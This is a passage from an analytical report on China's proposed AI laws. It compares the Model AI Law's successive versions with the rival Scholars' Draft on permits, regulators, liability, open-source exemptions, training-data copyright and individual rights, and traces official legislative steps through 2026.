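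Article 69 gives companies a strong reason to invest in compliance, but its wording is very generous. It has no exception for serious harm, so an 80 million yuan fine could fall to zero. It also doesn't name the evaluator, set the standard or require the compliance program to have existed before the violation, so a company could perhaps build one after the regulator caught it. The applicant could still claim compensation, because the article covers only administrative and criminal liability.

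Leniency under Article 55 is more predictable, because the Office would publish a list of minor violations that carry no penalty. It would respond to these with criticism, guidance and meetings with the company.

### Public support and safety spending

Articles 15 to 22 commit the state to supporting the industry with public computing power, shared public data, university training and investment funds. They also encourage government bodies to try AI first and give priority to buying safe and reliable products. The articles contain no budgets or deadlines, so a company would find it hard to sue for access to computing power.

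Cheng Ying's essay for Yang and colleagues describes a real need for data. She reports that most Chinese large models train on foreign open-source datasets. Chinese datasets draw mainly on local government portals and major news sites, because copyright keeps out commercial data and academic databases.

Version 2.0 has more specific incentives. In his essay in the same collection, Zhou Hui describes tax credits for developers and providers that invest in AI safety, as well as the "AI special zones", which would have to stay within the unity of national law. He doesn't give a rate for the credit or define which spending qualifies. Because 安全 can mean both "safety" and "security", a company might claim the credit for routine cybersecurity or content filters and spend nothing extra on keeping its models under human control, unless the law defined the term narrowly.

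Zhou also proposes reducing or waiving some of developers' duties to protect personal information when they build foundation models. This would lower developers' costs but reduce protection for the people whose data they use. Zhou and colleagues write that version 3.0 also helps small and medium-sized companies through tax incentives and third-party evaluation.

### Open-source models

Version 1.0 encourages open-source platforms and communities, but Chen pointed out in 2023 that it did not treat open-source models separately. Chen argued in Webster and Zhou's forum that researchers who publish a model may lack the resources for continuing compliance work. Chen also argued that open models spread knowledge and put competitive pressure on dominant firms that keep their models private.

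An open-source developer also can't fully perform some duties in version 1.0. Article 34 requires developers to suspend a model after an incident, and Article 43 requires them to cut off a company that breaks the law, but they can't do either for copies that people have already downloaded.

Version 2.0 partly addresses Chen's criticism by allowing liability to be reduced or removed, under certain conditions, for those who offer AI free of charge and as open source. Zhou's essay also describes special compliance guidelines and measures to encourage government bodies to buy open-source products that meet national standards. The essay doesn't give the conditions for reduced liability. Lower liability also wouldn't necessarily remove the continuing duties that worried Chen, such as risk management or the outside supervisors for a foundation model. Exempting services with few users from filing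 would help some small projects more directly.

Yao Xu, a scholar at Fudan University, gives a practical reason for limiting liability. Anyone can download and use an open model, so it is hard to connect later harm to the original developer. Yao also acknowledges calls for more safety valves in open models, but considers them difficult to implement. The argument is persuasive when a later user causes harm by changing a model, but weaker when the flaw was there at release. Because nobody can recall an open model, testing before release matters more. A sensible condition for reduced liability would therefore be that the developer had done this testing and published the results.

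The relief could also extend well beyond the poorly funded researchers in Chen's example. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, an analysis of Chinese policy on models whose trained parameters are public, uses Kimi K3 as its leading example. The Chinese startup Moonshot AI released the model in July 2026, and it ranked first on a frontend coding leaderboard based on blind tests by developers. An exemption based only on price and openness would give such a company the same relief as a university laboratory.

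### Safe harbour and training data

MLex reports that Version 3.0 strengthens a "safe harbour" from infringement liability for providers of generative AI services. On the internet, a safe harbour usually protects a platform from liability for what its users post if the platform removes infringing material after receiving notice. In 2024, Cheng had called for such a notice-and-delete rule for AI.

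The rule is hard to transfer because a generative service produces the material itself, though at a user's request. The Interim Measures refer to "services" but give providers the responsibility of content producers, so the question can be argued either way. If a user asks an image service for a picture of a protected cartoon character, the provider can delete that picture after a complaint, but the model can still make another. An effective rule would probably also have to require filters on later requests and outputs.

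Zhou and colleagues present the safe harbour as a way to balance innovation and accountability when causes are uncertain or several parties share responsibility. Their summary does not state the safe harbour's conditions or how it fits with the presumption of fault in version 1.0. If both rules applied, a provider that removed the picture promptly might escape liability even if it had neglected a duty that would have prevented the infringement.

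Copying works to train a model also raises a copyright question. Version 2.0 proposes both statutory licensing and fair use, according to Zhou Hui. A statutory license lets a developer use a work without permission but normally requires payment, while fair use requires neither. Under the fair use test Cheng suggests, training must transform the original work without interfering with its normal use or unreasonably harming the copyright holder. The author would keep the right to be credited.

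MLex reports that Version 3.0 recommends clarifying the fair-use rules for training open-source foundation models. If the law limited fair use to those models, developers would have a reason to publish their models, and closed competitors would have to find another legal basis or negotiate licenses. Authors might object that copying harms them just as much when the resulting model is open. A company could also train an open model under the exception and then charge customers to use it, so the law would need to specify whether fair use covered that business.

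## The rival draft and the law China has yet to pass

Seven months after version 1.0 of the Model AI Law, a second group of scholars published a complete alternative, the Scholars' Draft. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) covers nearly the same companies but relies much less on advance approval. The group consists of Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and legal scholars from six universities. Several of them, including Cheng, Han Xuzhi and Zheng Zhifeng, also wrote essays for the collection by Yang and colleagues, so their advice there is partly a defense of their own draft.

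Wang and colleagues are all listed among the creators of version 3.0 of the Model AI Law. They describe that draft as centralized and precautionary, and the Scholars' Draft as flexible and tiered. The two texts support this contrast on permits and regulators, but much less clearly on liability.

| | Model AI Law | Scholars' Draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk AI | Permit for anything on the negative list | Extra duties for "critical AI", with no new general permit |
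| Regulator | One National AI Office | Existing departments under a coordination mechanism |
| Presumed fault | Any AI, once the claimant shows a breach of duty | Critical AI only, but without proof of a breach |
| Free open-source AI | Liability reduced or removed on conditions (version 2.0) | Outside the law altogether |
| Individual rights | Mainly for users | A separate chapter, with some rights for anyone significantly affected |

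### Permits or extra duties

The Scholars' Draft requires a license only where another law or a State Council regulation already does (Article 49), with a separate rule for self-driving vehicles. It relies mainly on heavier duties for "critical AI", which includes AI in critical information infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, size and use. Other laws and regulations could add to this category.

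Regulators would identify critical AI and announce the results. Providers would have to register within seven working days of receiving notice. Developers and providers of critical AI would also need an emergency plan, a risk assessment at least once a year and a dedicated safety team under a named head. The draft is stricter than the word "flexible" suggests, because even ordinary AI would need a risk assessment before launch.

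Neither draft settles whether hiring tools are covered. Under the Scholars' Draft, that would probably depend on whether ranking applicants significantly affects their "dignity". The firm with the hiring model could keep selling it while regulators decided, because its duty to register begins only when the regulator notifies it. Under the Model AI Law, the firm would need a permit as soon as the National AI Office listed the product.

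The disadvantage is that regulators might not examine a dangerous system until it is already on the market. This matters most for very capable models. The Scholars' Draft has an article on general-purpose AI, which it defines as AI with broad cognitive abilities that people can apply in many fields. Developers would have to use "value alignment", meaning techniques that make a system act in line with human values, and report regular safety assessments to the regulator. This article is more specific about safety than the Model AI Law's article on foundation models, but gives the regulator no power to approve a release beforehand.

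### One regulator or several

Under the Scholars' Draft, each State Council department would supervise AI in its own field. A national coordination mechanism would plan strategy and draw up common rules for areas such as ethics reviews and AI classification. This arrangement would be easier for the government to adopt than a National AI Office because no ministry would have to give up its powers.

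Companies would gain less. In the collection by Yang and colleagues, Cheng reports that businesses struggle to understand how the assessment of large models relates to ethics review, which partly overlaps with it. She wants the law to establish a unified assessment system and name the regulators. The coordination mechanism could help unify assessment, but the draft has no procedure for deciding which department is in charge when two claim authority over the same product.

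### Fault and open-source models

The Model AI Law presumes fault for all AI, but only once the claimant has shown a breach of duty. The Scholars' Draft presumes fault only for critical AI, but its Article 85 requires the provider to prove that it was not at fault even if the claimant has shown no breach.

For ordinary AI, the same Article 85 makes a provider liable if it failed in its duties and someone suffered damage. It doesn't mention any chance to disprove fault. Read literally, the supposedly lighter draft is easier for claimants in both situations, though a court might well read a fault requirement into it. Article 85 is weaker in that it covers only providers, while the Model AI Law's presumption also covers developers.

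Under the Scholars' Draft, the job applicant who suspects age discrimination would benefit if the hiring model counted as critical AI, because she would not have to find out which duty the firm had neglected. That is probably the hardest part of her case. The draft also allows punitive damages in serious cases where a company knew of a significant safety risk and did nothing. The firm's maximum fine would be 5% of its revenue (100 million yuan) instead of 4%. However, the draft is just as unclear about whether the percentage or the fixed sum of 50 million yuan sets the limit.

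The Scholars' Draft entirely exempts free open-source AI, scientific research, and personal or household use. A company that builds a product on a free open model would still be responsible for the product.

This exemption is simpler than the conditional relief in version 2.0 of the Model AI Law, but it has no size limit. Even the most capable foundation models would be exempt from the duties for critical AI if their developers released them openly and free of charge.

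### The chapter on individual rights

The Scholars' Draft has a chapter of nine articles on rights, covering equal treatment, information, privacy, explanations, ownership of AI-generated content, workers, disadvantaged groups, help with using AI, and complaints. The Model AI Law has similar protections in places but no comparable chapter.

The Model AI Law gives the right to an explanation to the user, in this case the employer. The Scholars' Draft gives it to any person or organisation whose rights the AI may significantly affect, so the job applicant could ask the firm to explain her ranking. She could also reject a decision made solely by AI and demand a new one with human involvement. If the firm refused, it would have to give reasons, and she could sue.

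The word "solely" is a possible loophole, since the firm could argue that a recruiter made the final choice, but the right to an explanation has no such limit. The chapter also forbids employers from punishing or dismissing workers based only on AI, but that article does not protect applicants.

Putting a right in the law may not be enough. In the 2023 forum by Webster and Zhou, Hunter Dorwart noted that the Personal Information Protection Law already has provisions on automated decisions that harm individuals, but he knew of no case in which anyone had enforced them.

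### Does China need a general AI law now?

Dorwart was more broadly concerned that a general AI law would overlap with data protection law. Companies could fold some new duties into work they already do, such as impact assessments, training logs and privacy notices. Other duties would be harder to fit into that work because the two laws divide responsibility differently. Privacy law distinguishes the company that decides how to use personal data from one that processes it on the first company's behalf, while the Model AI Law distinguishes developers from providers.

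In the hiring example, the employer would probably have the main duties for applicants' data, but the firm would have most of those for the AI. Dorwart expected such mismatches to raise new questions about liability in commercial contracts, and duplicate filings and security assessments to complicate compliance. The Scholars' Draft would not avoid this, since it restates many privacy duties in its own words.

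Supporters of a general AI law point to the weakness of the current rules, which Zhou Hui considers too low in rank and too narrow. The Interim Measures, for example, require AI providers to respect intellectual property when they train models. But Zeng Lin, a lawyer quoted in Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), explains that these are only departmental rules. A court can use them to judge whether a company took proper care, but not as the direct legal basis for finding an infringement. The article suggests fixing this by amending the Copyright Law and issuing judicial guidance, so the low rank of the current rules is a stronger argument for better legislation than for a single AI law.

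Wang Yi of the Institute of Law gives a stronger reason for a single law. In a 2026 article on trust, Wang Yi argues that separate rules overlap, define the same terms differently and sometimes contradict one another. One law would give companies stable expectations and regulators a common standard, which would make selective enforcement harder. Wang Yi would limit the law to basic requirements, such as data security, explanations and traceable responsibility, and leave technical detail to rules that regulators can update.

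Wang Yi's proposal also differs from the Model AI Law on permits. It would require filing and a substantive review by the regulator for high-risk algorithms, while others would file afterwards. The substantive review could work much like a permit in practice, but Wang Yi does not propose a negative list.

Zhi Zhenfeng, Wang Yi's colleague, prefers to continue with rules for particular fields. He told Legal Daily that AI is used in such different industries that a comprehensive law could become a set of empty principles. Court cases, local legislation and pilot programs would provide experience for a later national law. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from China's regulation of self-driving cars and financial AI, where local experiments came before national standards. Zhou Hanhua, the CASS scholar who worked on the 2005 privacy draft, has also argued for issuing lower-ranking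 rules first, according to Wang Yi's survey of the debate.

Like Zhou Hui, Zhi wants to raise the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment to a higher legal rank. They disagree mostly about timing. Zhi would wait until lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how current regulation works in practice. The conditions are sensible, but he gives no test for when they are met, so they could justify waiting almost indefinitely.

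A middle course is possible. Zheng, a co-drafter of the Scholars' Draft, argues in the collection by Yang and colleagues that an AI law should stay broad and leave gaps for later laws on data or particular uses. Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, told Legal Daily that the law should identify the important issues and settle who decides them and by what procedure. A short law of this kind could fix the problem of rank without regulating every use of AI, and it would be compatible with the government's recent plans.

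### Official steps from 2024 to 2026

The State Council had first listed an AI law in its 2023 plan. The main official steps since then are:

- **May 2024:** The State Council's plan again listed a draft AI law, and the NPC Standing Committee's plan included projects on the "healthy development" of AI for preparatory deliberation. Wang and colleagues add that the science ministry confirmed in August that the draft law was on the State Council's agenda.
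- **1 January 2026:** An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect with a new article on AI. It commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethics rules and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision.
- **March 2026:** Justice minister He Rong said that the government would speed up its study of legislation on AI and other fields that year.
- **11 May 2026:** The State Council's new plan called for faster "comprehensive legislation" on the healthy development of AI. It also called for separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses.
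- **3 November 2026:** Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised to speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the statement, as well as He's earlier remark.

The State Council's 2024 plan named a draft law, while the 2026 plan refers to comprehensive legislation, which need not mean a single statute. The word "foundational" in Wang Ruomeng's November statement suggests a return to one central law. But Wang also promised rules for specific uses, so the government seems to be pursuing both approaches.

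The Standing Committee has been more cautious than the State Council. In its 2026 plan, the committee directs the responsible bodies to proceed with research and drafting and says it will schedule any debate as circumstances permit, Legal Daily reported. A general AI law is unlikely before well into 2027, since a bill normally needs three readings and no bill has been published.

Public discussion has also been less uniform than the official announcements. *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (China Daily, July 2026) introduces excerpts from the Legal Daily interview by stating that China intends to speed up legislation, yet the excerpts recommend sector rules first. They also merge Zhi's and Dai's answers, so the Chinese original is the safer source for either scholar's opinion.

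### Is the Model AI Law shaping official texts?

None of these official steps adopts the negative list, a single AI regulator or the Model AI Law's rule on fault. The plans and the November statement list subjects for legislation but do not specify the legal tools. The new article in the Cybersecurity Law creates neither a permit nor a regulator.

The Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. A People's Daily Online commentary, *最高法意见划出边界，助力AI跑得更快、更稳* (2026), describes separate levels of responsibility for developers, platforms and users in intellectual property cases. Both scholarly drafts also divide responsibility by role, but so do many other AI rules. Under China's Civil Code, courts presume fault only where a law provides for it, so the legislature would have to create any general presumption of fault for AI.

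Local legislation is closer to the drafts in its treatment of open source. In August 2026 Hangzhou published a draft regulation with a full chapter on the subject. It includes an exemption from liability for open-source data and more room for fair use of copyrighted training data, according to the city newspaper report *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* (2026). The Model AI Law and the Scholars' Draft both support open source and fair use, so we can't tell from the similarity which, if either, the city's drafters used. Hangzhou also has a large AI industry that would want such rules anyway.

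Even close similarities in wording can mislead, because Chinese drafters often reuse language from existing laws. The Model AI Law's criteria for the negative list, for instance, use nearly the same words as the Data Security Law of 2021 uses to classify data, and the Scholars' Draft classifies AI with a similar formula. Both drafts also follow the Personal Information Protection Law's scheme of fines, including the 50 million yuan maximum. If these passages appeared in an official AI law, they would more likely have come from the earlier statutes than from either draft.

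The phrase "comprehensive legislation" is another weak clue. Zhou Hui used it in the title of a late 2025 article in the Institute's *Chinese Journal of Law*, about six months before it appeared in the State Council's plan. But the phrase is an ordinary legal term for the opposite of sector rules, and the debate was already years old by then.

Better evidence would be an official explanatory note that credits the Model AI Law, or a provision unusual enough that drafters are unlikely to have thought of it independently, such as a mostly external body to supervise each foundation model. Influence among scholars is easier to document. Wang Yi cites Zhou's 2025 article for a scheme in which liability changes over an AI system's life. Fault is presumed during design and development, but once the public can use the system, liability is mainly strict, meaning it requires no fault. Zhou may therefore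 have moved beyond the single liability rule in version 1.0.

The Model AI Law also has more competitors than it did in 2024. Nanjing University scholars published a draft in April 2026, and Zhejiang University followed in the autumn. The Zhejiang team cut its text from 174 articles to 99 over almost six months, visited more than 20 companies and held discussions with ministries, according to Red Star News, *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). The team also did research for Hangzhou's AI regulation while working on the draft, so it has at least one documented connection to official lawmaking. Caixin reported that the Zhejiang draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work and too many procedures before launch.

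Sun Xiaoxia, who presented the Zhejiang draft, bases its risk levels on whether a system's ability to act and its reliability fit the task. The draft presumes that tasks affecting employment are high-impact, which would include the hiring model. It also bans some uses. Sun acknowledges that the team still has to work out how to test a system's "cognitive maturity" and how large a mismatch must be before it counts.

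The privacy law is a discouraging precedent for all these drafts, since very little of the scholars' 2005 text survived in it. One case isn't enough to predict the fate of the Model AI Law, especially as officials are now working on AI legislation much sooner after the first academic draft. But the precedent is particularly relevant to the National AI Office. In the forum by Webster and Zhou, Mingli Shi recalls that Zhou Hanhua had argued for a new agency dedicated to personal data. The 2021 law instead kept several regulators under a coordinator, which is much closer to what the Scholars' Draft proposes for AI.
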